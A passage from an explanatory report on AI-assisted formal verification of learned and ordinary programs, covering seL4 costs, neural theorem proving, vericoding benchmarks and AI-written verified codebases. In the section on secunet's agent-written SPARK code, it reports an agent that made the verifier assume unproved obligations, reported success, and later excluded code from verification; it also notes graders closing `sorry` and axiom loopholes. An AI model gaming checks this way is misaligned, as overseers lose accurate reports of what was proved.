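Verification had a much larger effect on the worst case. By a conservative calculation, seL4 could take up to 481 microseconds to respond to an interrupt. Its developers estimated that 60 microseconds would be possible without verification, compared with 41 for the commercial system QNX. To respond faster, seL4 would need more places where long operations can pause, and each would require invariants that are hard to prove. For a medical device or an aircraft, the worst-case delay can matter more than the average speed.

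Some verified code is faster than the alternatives. SampCert is a set of Lean programs that generate the random noise used in differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. More than 12,000 lines of proof show that the noise has the right distribution. According to the Lean team, SampCert generates discrete Gaussian noise more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, an existing privacy library. Amazon uses SampCert in a data-sharing service.

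The SampCert result shows that verified code need not be slower than unverified code, although a comparison with one library can't separate the effect of verification from that of a better algorithm. A purpose-built tool, rather than Lean's compiler, translates the working code, and users have to trust that tool.

Proofs can help programmers make code faster, because a program can skip a check that an invariant makes unnecessary. In one case, programmers used knowledge from the seL4 proof to reduce an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

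### Programs that are retrained often

A person who edits a program usually changes only a small part of it, so most of the proof still holds. Retraining can produce a program that shares no lines with the old one. The specification stays the same, but the invariants may change, and the proof may have to be redone from scratch.

Suppose a company retrains a 100-line program every week and has people verify each version. At seL4's estimated repeat cost of $127 per line, verifying each version would cost $12,700, or about $660,000 a year. Operating-system code is unusually hard to verify, so many learned programs would cost less to verify. Even so, paying people to write a new proof every week makes sense only if errors are very expensive.

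It is often better to prove something that retraining leaves unchanged. Leroy describes a method from compilers called a verified validator. An unverified program produces code, and a validator checks it. The developers prove once that any code the validator accepts is correct, though the validator may also reject correct code. CompCert has used this method since 2013 to decide which values to keep in the processor's fast registers. The procedure that makes the choice can be complicated, and developers can change it without changing the proof.

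For a learned program, the training procedure takes the place of the unverified part of the compiler. Bastani and colleagues check their Pong controller in a similar way. Z3 can examine each new decision tree in seconds, although users have to trust Z3 and the translation into formulas. If retraining changes only the numbers in a fixed formula, as it might for the pendulum controller, developers could prove safety for every set of numbers that satisfies certain inequalities. After each retraining, a computer would only have to check those inequalities.

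A validator can also check each answer instead of the program. If a company uses a learned rule to assign jobs to machines, a few lines of verified code could check that no machine has received more jobs than its memory can hold, and switch to a simple assignment if one has. The company could then retrain the rule without a new proof. Zhu and colleagues' guard for neural networks has the same advantage, because its safety proof assumes nothing about the network.

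Checking answers helps only when it is easier than finding them. To check a maximum, a validator has to compare it with every number in the list, which takes as long as computing it. A user who has a verified maximum program has no reason to keep a learned one. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a validator that accepts enough good programs to be useful. Without one, each retrained program needs its own proof, and the method is practical only if a machine can write that proof too.

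## How do models learn to write proofs about code?

Proofs suit machine learning well because the kernel checks every attempt. A model can attempt thousands of theorems and train on the proofs the kernel accepts, without human labels.

Making more attempts doesn't make a proof that passes the kernel less reliable either, unless the kernel has a bug. By contrast, testing more candidate programs loosens the bound on a learned program's error.

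The grader still has to close some loopholes. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a proof and declare new axioms. In its tests on Lean, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) therefore rejects any attempt that uses `sorry`, a new axiom or one of several other known ways to bypass the kernel.

### Proof states and proof steps

A proof state is a list of the statements left to prove, called goals, each with the assumptions available for it. A proof step is a command, usually a tactic, that turns one proof state into another. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

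In the Lean proof about the maximum program, for example, the state after the induction and the split into cases includes this goal:

```
assume: the claim holds for vs, whatever the starting value
assume: m < v
prove:  the claim holds for v :: vs when the starting value is m
```

The step `simp [largest, h]` uses the assumption m < v to rewrite the program's result on the longer list as its result on vs with starting value v. The induction hypothesis applies to that result, so the goal now nearly matches one of the assumptions.

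To get training data, researchers replay existing proofs and record the state before each step. He et al., who train models on the proofs of the seL4 microkernel, extracted 181,887 pairs of states and steps from about 26,000 theorems. The states matter because many seL4 proofs are short lists of commands that reveal little about the reasoning. For example, a line may just call `wp`, a tactic that works backwards through code from its postcondition, and only the proof state shows what that achieved.

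### Predicting steps and searching

A model trained on such pairs can propose the next step for a state it has never seen. Some of its proposals will be wrong, so the system tries many and keeps a tree of the states they lead to. OpenAI's GPT-f introduced this kind of search with a language model in 2020, according to the lecture slides *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*. He and colleagues' search for Isabelle works roughly like this:

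```
put the theorem's starting state in the tree
repeat until the budget runs out:
    take the (up to) five unexplored states with the best scores
    for each of them, ask the model for 128 next steps
    for each step:
        run it in Isabelle
        if Isabelle rejects it, run repaired versions of it
        for each new state:
            if no goals are left, return the proof
            if it repeats an earlier state or has a counterexample, drop it
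            otherwise, score it and add it to the tree
run an automatic prover on the 16 best states
```

The score is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the steps leading to a state. Multiplying the probabilities instead would penalise long proofs. For example, three steps at 50% each multiply to 12.5%, which is lower than a single step at 20%, even though each of the three steps was more probable.

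A proof search can discard a state when a counterexample shows that its goal is false. Suppose a step in the maximum proof drops the assumption m < v and leaves the goal m ≤ v. This goal is false when m = 5 and v = 0, so it can't be proved. Isabelle has two tools that search for such values. For one seL4 theorem about adding machine numbers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicate states, and 52% of the remaining states had counterexamples, so only about a quarter were worth exploring.

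The repairs are simple. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real ones with similar names. If the tactic doesn't fit the goal, the system tries the same lemmas with a dozen common tactics. The automatic prover at the end, Sledgehammer, passes a goal and possibly relevant lemmas to several solvers, then tries to turn any answer into an ordinary Isabelle proof.

### Finding lemmas and repairing whole proofs

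A model can't remember every lemma in a large library, and it won't have seen those added since its training. Retrieval searches the library for lemmas that resemble the current goal and adds them to the model's input. ReProver, a 2023 system for Lean, worked this way. According to the thesis *Monte Carlo Tree Search Applications to Neural Theorem Proving*, it proved 51.2% of its test theorems at the first attempt. When the thesis's other search methods were applied to the steps ReProver proposes, those steps turned out to contain proofs of only about 55.0% of the theorems, so there was more to gain from improving the proposals than from improving the search.

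The model can also write a whole proof, run it, and revise it using the error messages. This needs fewer calls to the prover and benefits directly from progress in general language models. *LeanTree* reports that methods working through intermediate states have lagged behind. Yao describes several refinements of the whole-proof approach. APOLLO uses Lean's errors to find the broken parts of a proof and repairs only those. Other systems first write an outline in which `sorry` stands for each missing part, then prove the parts separately.

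An outline helps only if the model can find the right intermediate claims. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate extra lemmas, such as special cases or useful consequences of the assumptions, that need not be part of the final proof. Proving these lemmas can reveal a strategy for the full proof. The system proved 88.1% of the theorems in miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level math problems.

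### Learning from the checker

Human-written proofs are a limited source of training data. In reinforcement learning, the model instead gets a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts its proof and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded steps more likely. The simplest version, expert iteration, alternates between attempting many theorems and training on the successful proofs. Each round can help the model prove slightly harder theorems.

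The weakness of this reward is that a failed proof earns nothing, however close it came. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem will need about a million attempts to learn anything from it. Training therefore has to include some problems the model can already solve occasionally. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also trains a network to estimate how promising a proof state is, which helps the search choose between unfinished proofs. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

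The most recent approach uses a general-purpose model, with no special training in proofs, as an agent inside the proof assistant. The agent searches the library, submits code, reads the errors and decides what to try next. Yao reports that such systems compete with specialised provers on standard benchmarks. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, is the coding agent Claude Code with extra tools for Lean.

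### Two experiments on seL4

The seL4 proofs took about 20 person-years, and two groups have tested how many of them a small model can now write. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters using a method they called AutoReal. They had a language model explain about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, given the proof state before and after each one. They then trained the smaller model to write whole proofs with an explanation after every step. The aim was for it to keep track of the proof state itself, without running Isabelle after each step.

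AutoReal proved 37.12% of 660 theorems with five attempts at each, and 51.67% (341 theorems) with up to 256. For many of the remaining theorems, the model's chance of writing a correct proof on any one attempt must be close to zero. If every theorem had been equally hard, the five-attempt result would imply a success rate of about 9% per attempt, and 256 attempts would have proved almost all of them.

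The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, from Selene, a system that used GPT-4. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Selene's 340 theorems were a selected sample, while Zhang and colleagues took every theorem in one important file from each of seL4's ten proof categories. In one category, the important files contained no theorems, so they used another file. They also gave AutoReal the lemmas and definitions that the human proof had used, so the model didn't have to find them.

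An ablation on 105 of the theorems measured how much these hints and the training each contributed. The original model proved one theorem. It proved 6 with the hints alone, 24 with the training alone, and 57 with both. The lemma hints more than doubled the trained model's score, but they were of little use to a model that hadn't learned how seL4 proofs work.

The system from He and colleagues has to find its own lemmas. Using a different fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and the search described above, it proved 77.6% of its test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. Most of the test theorems are a random sample from across the project, so the training data may include closely related theorems. On theorems from three parts of seL4 that were not in the training data, the system proved about 70%.

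The scores of 77.6% and 51.67% are not evidence that one system is better than the other, because the test theorems differ so much. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method on their own test set with the newer model GPT-4o, it proved only 5.6% of the theorems. Selene's original sample contained only theorems whose human proofs were at most five steps long.

He and colleagues tested several versions of their system on 200 theorems:

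| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, a general model | 5.5% |
| With tree search | 12.5% |
| With tree search and retrieval | 33.0% |
| With tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Small fine-tuned model with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Without fine-tuning, the small model proved nothing, even with tree search. He and colleagues also gave one theorem to two much larger models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both misused `wp` and cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages didn't help. One theorem is weak evidence about large models, and stronger models have appeared since. The fine-tuned system made similar mistakes. When it failed, about 61% of the errors came from citing a lemma, tactic or constant that was not available.

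### Why proving a given lemma is easier

These systems proved mostly easy theorems. The theorems that He and colleagues' system solved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test set. The system proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. AutoReal's 341 successful proofs contain 670 steps, or about two each.

Both experiments also leave the hardest part of the work to people. Each test removes one lemma's proof but keeps its statement and all the lemmas before it. A system given seL4's invariants, for example, doesn't have to invent them. In a new project, someone has to decide which facts are worth proving, in what form and in what order, so that each follows easily from the earlier ones.

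The maximum program is a small example of the problem. Its proof requires someone to think of the general statement that covers every starting value, but a benchmark built from the finished proof would give the model that statement.

The chance of failure also grows with the number of lemmas. If a new result needs ten lemmas, and a system has an independent 77.6% chance of proving each one, it will prove all ten only about 8% of the time. A person could fill the gaps, but would first have to work out whether each missing lemma is false or just hard to prove.

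Models can sometimes do without a well-chosen lemma by writing a longer proof. For example, the human proof of one seL4 theorem about the code that handles memory faults is a single line that relies on several lemmas written for this purpose. The system from He et al. used none of them and wrote a 29-step proof instead. The proof checker accepts both, though the longer proof may be harder to repair when the code changes.

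### Does tree search help a strong agent?

Tree search helped the small models on seL4, and Yao's thesis tests whether it also helps a strong general model, using 423 Lean tasks that each require a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. Many involve ordinary data structures and algorithms. The hardest 62 concern arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography uses.

As a baseline, Yao had a single agent work on each task in one continuous conversation. The agent could reason, submit code and search Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. With at most 50 model calls per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks. In an earlier test with only five attempts, no reasoning and no search tool, it had solved 24.6%.

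The tree search replaces the usual numerical score with a language model's judgement. A parent agent suggests a strategy and starts a subagent, which works on the task for up to ten calls. If the subagent fails, the parent can let it continue or start another from any earlier point in the tree with a different strategy. Yao hoped this would stop the model from sticking with a poor strategy just because it had started with it.

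| Calls to the model | All tasks: single agent | All tasks: tree search | Hardest 62: single agent | Hardest 62: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.3% | 56.5% | 19.4% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 74.5% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| 30 | 89.6% | 83.2% | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 88.2% | 87.1% | 72.6% |

Overall, the tree search solved fewer tasks than the single agent at every budget. On the hardest tasks, it led with 10 or 20 calls, but by only two tasks out of 62. With more calls, the single agent did much better.

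Yao's earlier designs suggest why. In the first, each tree node was a partial proof, as in He and colleagues' search, and new subagents did not inherit earlier subagents' searches or attempts. The subagents made about 11 library searches per submission, compared with about 5 for the single agent, and this design solved only 67.8% of the tasks. Keeping the whole conversation at each node raised the figure to 81.8%, and letting new subagents branch from those conversations raised it to 88.2%. A general model seems to benefit more from the record of failed attempts than from the partial proof they produced. A small model trained to predict one step from the current state does not use such a record, so it loses nothing when the search jumps to another branch.

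The single agent scores 95.0% on these tasks, so they are too easy to show what a better search could add. Yao also notes that the later stages of GPT-5.4's training may have included some of them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence so far that models can build long chains of lemmas. Levent Alpöge released its 17 million lines of Lean on November 20, 2026, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files. The proof is 85 times as long as the original seL4 proof, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

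The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a day, though no one could have read it in that time. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib; the code compiles; two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement; and several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a log of such checks, reports that one independent kernel checked the full exported proof in under 28 minutes.

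According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that Lean's library lacked.

The proof was also far longer than it needed to be. Volunteers tried to shorten it by automatically deleting unused code, but Jay reports that this could remove only about 8%. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the 76,000-line version proves exactly the same theorems. It is more than 220 times shorter than the original and less than half as long as the seL4 proof, although it relies on Mathlib for much of the mathematics. So the length of a machine-written proof is a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty.

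*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine account of the work, which describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The proof shows that a model working with an expert can invent and prove a very large number of lemmas, but not that it can do so from a theorem statement alone.

### From mathematics to code

Scores are much higher on competition mathematics than on seL4. Zhang and colleagues list Lean systems that prove between 88.9% and 99.6% of the problems in miniF2F. Those systems differ from AutoReal in size and method, so the gap alone doesn't measure how hard proofs about code are. But such proofs also pose problems of their own.

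Proof libraries for code are smaller than those for mathematics. According to Lean's website, its mathematics library, Mathlib, has nearly two million lines, and building formal proofs from scratch is impractical. Proofs about code can reuse mathematical facts about numbers and lists, and the proof about the maximum program uses several of them. But facts about seL4's permission tables exist only in the seL4 project. A new project has few lemmas to retrieve and few proofs to train on. Some of the tools are also new. The verifier Velvet, for example, was released in October 2025, according to Lean's timeline.

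Definitions are longer too. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state in terms that mathematicians have used for more than a century. Even the simplest abstract specification of seL4 takes about 3,000 lines, and a theorem about one operation may depend on definitions in many files. The model has to expand enough of these definitions to expose the facts it needs without making the goal too long to work with. This choice greatly affects how many theorems it can prove. AutoReal improved from 24 theorems to 57 when it received the right lemmas and definitions.

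Code is easier in other ways. Many proofs about programs require working through a large number of cases but no new ideas, and a false claim about a program often has a small counterexample that a tool can find automatically. Yao's results show that a general model can write correct proofs about short programs without fine-tuning for the task.

Thin libraries may become less of an obstacle if models can write the missing lemmas themselves, as Claude did for much of the mathematics behind the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel checks every lemma, so adding more doesn't make the result less reliable. But the kernel can't check whether a model's formal definition of a programming language matches the real language, so people still have to check the definitions that a theorem's statement depends on, even if they never read its proof.

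Learned programs are often closer to Yao's tasks than to seL4. A program that finds a maximum or adds two binary numbers is a few self-contained lines that use only numbers and lists, so its proof can draw on an existing library. A learned scheduling rule in a data centre is harder to verify. Before a model could start proving that the rule never overloads a machine, somebody would have to write a formal description of the machines and of the software that carries out the rule's decisions.

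## How much verified code can AI produce, and at what cost?

By late 2026, AI systems could prove the correctness of nearly every program in several collections of short programs, for a few cents to a few dollars per program. Each task came with a specification. The systems finished whole codebases less reliably, and the largest verified project they helped build needed a great deal of human design.

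### Writing a program and its proof together

Vericoding means having a language model write both a program and the proof that it meets a given formal specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and collected 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are for Lean, 3,029 for Dafny and 2,334 for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One task is to add two binary numbers. The precondition is that both inputs are lists of 0s and 1s, and the postcondition is that the output is also such a list and represents the sum of the two input numbers.

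For most tasks, Bursuc and colleagues gave each of nine models five attempts. After a failed attempt, the model received the verifier's error messages and could change the program, the proof or both. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

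The gaps between languages probably have several causes. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but Verus programs use machine integers, so the model must also prove that no calculation overflows. Verus is also newer, so models have trained on less of it. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had trained mainly on proofs about mathematics, not code. These models also received the proof state only five times per task, whereas a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

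Models did better when they were given the program and only had to supply the proof. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such tasks, the best score in June 2024 was 68%, from Claude 3 Opus. By September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 89%. Counting a task as solved if any of the tested models succeeded gives 96%, so the rise from 68% to 96% reflects both better models and pooled results.

### Two harder benchmarks

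In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argued that easy tasks had inflated the vericoding scores. The tasks also differed between languages, so success in one might require proving only that array accesses stay in bounds, while success in another required proving full correctness. Their benchmark has 77 textbook algorithms, such as inserting an item into a self-balancing tree, with equivalent specifications in all three languages. With up to 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

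These figures include only solutions that a second language model classified as using the requested algorithm. Without that condition, the best result in Lean was 26%.

*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a proving service that beat that score within the year. The service uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no task-specific training. Eureka wrote a program and a proof in Lean for each of the 77 tasks. The average task cost 9 cents at the model's off-peak list prices, including failed attempts, and the median task took 49 minutes. Eureka accepted any program that met the specification, whichever algorithm it used, so the comparable earlier score is 26%.

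Eureka also had up to 10,000 turns per run instead of 15 rounds, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much the models improved. The extra turns matter less to someone who only wants a verified program, because Lean's kernel checks the final proof however many attempts came before it.

The second benchmark, from Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, contains 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. It tests each stage of the work separately. The best model overall, GPT-5.5, had these scores on its first attempt:

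| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write a program from a description in English | 97.5% |
| Write the formal specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Prove a given program against a given specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

Proof was clearly the weakest stage. With up to ten rounds of repair, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% of a sample of 200 problems.

Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. They work at Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier they used. The verifier translated each program and its specification into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check.

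To find out whether the model or the move to Lean made the difference, Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 49 within ten attempts, including 18 on the first. The Verus proofs had been online since May, so the model may have seen some in training. No Lean proofs of these problems existed, although the Rust code and its Verus invariants were public.

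Cheaper models could do much of the same work. When GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and Opus 5.5 handled only the ones Luna failed to prove, the recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643, although the cost of some sessions was not recorded.

The proofs cost $1,792 for 1,007 contest problems averaging about 37 lines of code, or roughly five cents per line. The estimate for repeating a project like seL4 was $127 per line, more than 2,000 times as much. The two figures measure different things, because the contest problems came with code and specifications, and a kernel is much harder to verify than a contest solution.

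### Larger pieces of software

Success rates fall when the programs are closer to ordinary software. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, mostly at Amazon Web Services, built a system called EasyProver around Claude Fable 5 (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026). EasyProver solved nearly all of several existing benchmarks, so they generated new tasks by having agents write Rust solutions to programming problems and translating the solutions into Lean. The proofs must handle fixed-size integers, possible failures and the translated loops, even where none of these affects the answer.

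EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. The agents that wrote the statements were told to make some of them false, and false statements can't be proved, so the figure may understate EasyProver's success rate on true ones.

Proofs from existing projects are not always harder. *VeriSoftBench* contains 500 proof tasks from open-source verification projects in Lean. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that general agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 tasks in a 100-task subset. However, each task requires only one proof in a project that people have already organised.

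*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) removed that help. Its benchmark has 43 multi-module codebases based on real projects. The agent receives the function signatures and 2,705 specifications, and must write all the functions and proofs. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, finished 27 of the 43 codebases in the 90 minutes allowed.

The same agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Those it missed tended to depend on the same few invariants, which it had never found, so retrying each specification separately would not have helped much. In the codebases that agents finished, helper lemmas made up about three quarters of the proof text, and nearly all of these codebases used some lemma for more than one specification.

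Stronger models have appeared since then, and some agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, so agents can probably finish more than 27 of these codebases now. But the results confirm that choosing the right lemmas is harder than proving them one at a time.

### What whole projects have proved

The benchmarks provide the specifications. In a complete project, the developers have to choose what to prove, and "verified" can refer to very different properties.

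Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes one such project in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Kim Morrison, an engineer on the Lean team, had Claude convert the widely used compression library zlib from C to Lean, with minimal human guidance. Claude then proved that compressing data and decompressing the result always returns the original, at every compression level, for data smaller than 2^30 bytes, or one gigabyte. The size limit comes from how Claude built the proof, not from the compression method.

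A program that didn't compress anything could also satisfy such a theorem. The evidence that the Lean version behaves like the original library is that it passed the library's existing tests. This account comes from the makers of Lean, who also report that Microsoft is using Lean to verify its cryptographic library, SymCrypt.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger collection of software at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote nearly all of its 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK. The verifier GNATprove derived 49,280 proof obligations from this code, each a formula that a solver has to prove, and all of them passed. Philipp chose the architecture, reviewed the specifications and gave general advice, but wrote no code or proofs for the agents' modules.

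Only some of the collection is proved functionally correct, meaning that the code computes what its specification requires. The rest is proved only to be free of run-time errors, meaning that no number overflows, no access goes outside an array, and no variable is read before it is set. A program meant to find the maximum of a list could ignore the list, return 0, and still be proved free of run-time errors.

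| Part | Lines of code | Functional correctness | Only absence of run-time errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | SHA-2, SHA-3, AES, X25519 | All post-quantum schemes, Ed25519 |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | Parsers | Code that handles signatures |
| TLS and messaging client | 15,000 | None | All |
| IPsec key exchange | 6,700 | None | All |
| SSH | 3,800 | None | All |
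| Hash map (written by a person) | 1,800 | All | None |

The three network protocols make up about a third of the code, and none of them has a proof that it follows its standard. The SSH code passed every proof even though it derived its encryption keys incorrectly, because no specification defined how to derive them.

Philipp estimates that the method needed 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand, based on a single case, the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. A junior developer had taken about six weeks to write a comparable version and prove that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agents took about six hours, which gives a factor of 40, and Philipp lowers this to 20 to allow for reviewing and for preparing the agents' instructions. Because the developer's proof covered only run-time errors, the estimate doesn't measure how much time agents save on proofs of functional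 correctness.

The agents also needed supervision. When one could not prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, it added statements that made GNATprove assume them, then reported success. Philipp banned this, but the agent later began excluding sections of code from verification.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly that wasn't designed with verification in mind. They proved a theorem about what can appear on the screen. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. The theorem holds even with eight processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment. It also applies to the compiled machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

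The proof guarantees only that the system never does something wrong, not that it will respond or that one program can't learn another's secrets. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor.

Claude Code wrote the proofs with heavy human involvement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked out the overall method in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The project took 102 days, including building the framework, whereas the original seL4 project took about 25 person-years for a kernel of similar size. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the effort saved, because the two projects proved different theorems and seL4's developers had far less earlier work to build on.

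The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the operating system. seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof per line of code, counting the C code that its proof did not cover. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the figure for the CompCert compiler at just over five. Part of the difference comes from the hardware detail in the xv6 proof, which follows each instruction through several stages. The xv6 proof may also be longer because agents can write long proofs cheaply.

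### Programs that do the same job can differ in how easily they verify

The maximum program appeared earlier both as a loop and as a recursive function. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, tested how much such choices matter. For each of 73 programming tasks, they had language models write four versions of the program, using either a loop or recursion and storing the data in either an array or a linked list. All 292 programs passed their tests. A model then added invariants and other annotations, and the verifier Why3 tried to prove each program correct, with up to two rounds of repair.

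Why3 proved 154 of the programs. It proved all four versions for 24 tasks, none for another 24, and only some for the remaining 25. It proved 84 of the 146 recursive programs and 70 of the 146 that used loops. Whether a program used arrays or lists made little difference.

Recursion probably helped because many of the specifications were recursive too. If the specification defines the sum of a list as its first element plus the sum of the rest, a recursive program follows the same steps, and each step of the proof matches a step of the program. With a loop, the proof needs a separate invariant.

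Of the 138 unproved programs, 62 had only one unproved goal left. One of the 62 was a loop that finds the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers alternately rise and fall. Yu and Martins completed its proof by adding the missing lemmas by hand, without changing the program.

At least one of the four versions passed for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single type, recursion over arrays. Some of this gain may come from having four attempts instead of one. Separating that effect from the benefit of using different types would require comparing the four versions with four separate attempts at the same type.

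### Is shorter code easier to prove?

Bursuc and colleagues found that vericoding success rates fell as the model's solution grew longer, while the length of the specification made less difference. This doesn't mean that shortening a program would make it easier to verify, because difficult tasks tend to need longer solutions.

In Vero, agents that finished a codebase wrote about as much program code as those that did not, but roughly twice as much proof.

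A shorter program can be harder to prove correct. Suppose the specification defines S(0) as 0 and S(n) as n + S(n − 1), which is the sum of the whole numbers up to n. A recursive program that copies this definition can be proved correct almost immediately. The program that returns n(n + 1)/2 has no recursion and is faster, but its proof needs induction.

How easily a program can be proved correct therefore depends less on its length than on how closely it follows its specification. A learner that selects for short programs may choose differently from the same candidates than one that selects for easily verified programs.

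A learner can easily use this, because it often has several programs that fit its examples. It can submit all of them to a verifier, or have a language model rewrite the best one in several ways, and keep a version that passes. If the proof covers the whole task, it doesn't matter how the learner chose the program.

Choosing programs this way can make them slower. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. In those cases the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. Zhao and colleagues saw the same behaviour when a model wrote a data structure for tracking which items belong to the same group but left out the step that makes it fast.

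The simpler programs were correct because the specifications did not require speed. A company that learned a scheduling rule this way could get a provably correct program that takes too long to run. To prevent this, the company would have to include a time limit in the specification or measure each candidate's speed separately.

### Was cost the main obstacle?

De Moura says verified software is rare because "the obstacle has always been cost", and expects AI to remove that obstacle. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann has made a similar argument. De Moura created Lean and so has an interest in the outcome, but benchmark results since then support the claim about proofs. In May 2026, the best model proved about one in seven VeriContest programs on its first attempt. By October, a system with a newer model and many more attempts had proved all of them, for about the price of a cup of coffee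 each.

Zhao et al. and Xie et al. both concluded earlier in 2026 that the problem was far from solved, citing low scores on harder tasks. Eureka has since exceeded the AlgoVeri scores in Lean. If the three stages were independent, multiplying GPT-5.5's separate scores would give about 7.7% for doing everything from an English description, close to the actual 6.8%. If every proof succeeded, the same calculation would give about 56%, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from the specifications.

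Serbanuta and colleagues did not test that stage, because their agents started from the benchmark's own specifications. Experts had reviewed those specifications, and the $1.20 per proof does not include the cost of that review. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

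De Moura accepts that this work remains, and expects specification to become the main task of software engineers. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as the cost of verification. AI has greatly reduced the cost of proving that a short program meets an existing specification. The xv6 project suggests that it also reduces the cost of verifying a small operating system, but two experts in the field spent 102 days directing the agents.

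The saving matters most for learned programs that change often. At the VeriContest rate of about five cents a line, verifying a new 100-line program every week would cost about $250 a year, compared with about $660,000 at seL4's rate. The lower figure holds only if each program is no harder to verify than a contest solution and the proof succeeds every week. It excludes the cost of writing the specification, which the company would pay only once if the task stayed the same.

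## Where does a learned program's specification come from, and what if it is wrong?

People often learn a program from examples because they cannot write the rule down, as with the videos of mice sniffing each other. Even proofs that take little effort are of limited use for such a program, because there is no full specification to prove it against. Its users can still prove a property that covers part of the task, or show that the program agrees with one they already trust. Failing that, they can infer a specification from text or data, but that specification may be wrong.

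### Properties that cover part of the task

People can often state a property that every right answer must have, even if they cannot define the right answer. For example, a dose calculator should never exceed the maximum dose, a credit rule should not lower an applicant's score because their income rose, and a controller should keep a pendulum within 23 degrees. These properties vary greatly in how many wrong programs they exclude.

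The faulty maximum program returns the larger of 0 and the list's largest element. The table compares it with the true maximum for all non-empty lists of integers.

| Property | True maximum | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| The result is at least every element | holds | holds |
| Raising an element never lowers the result | holds | holds |
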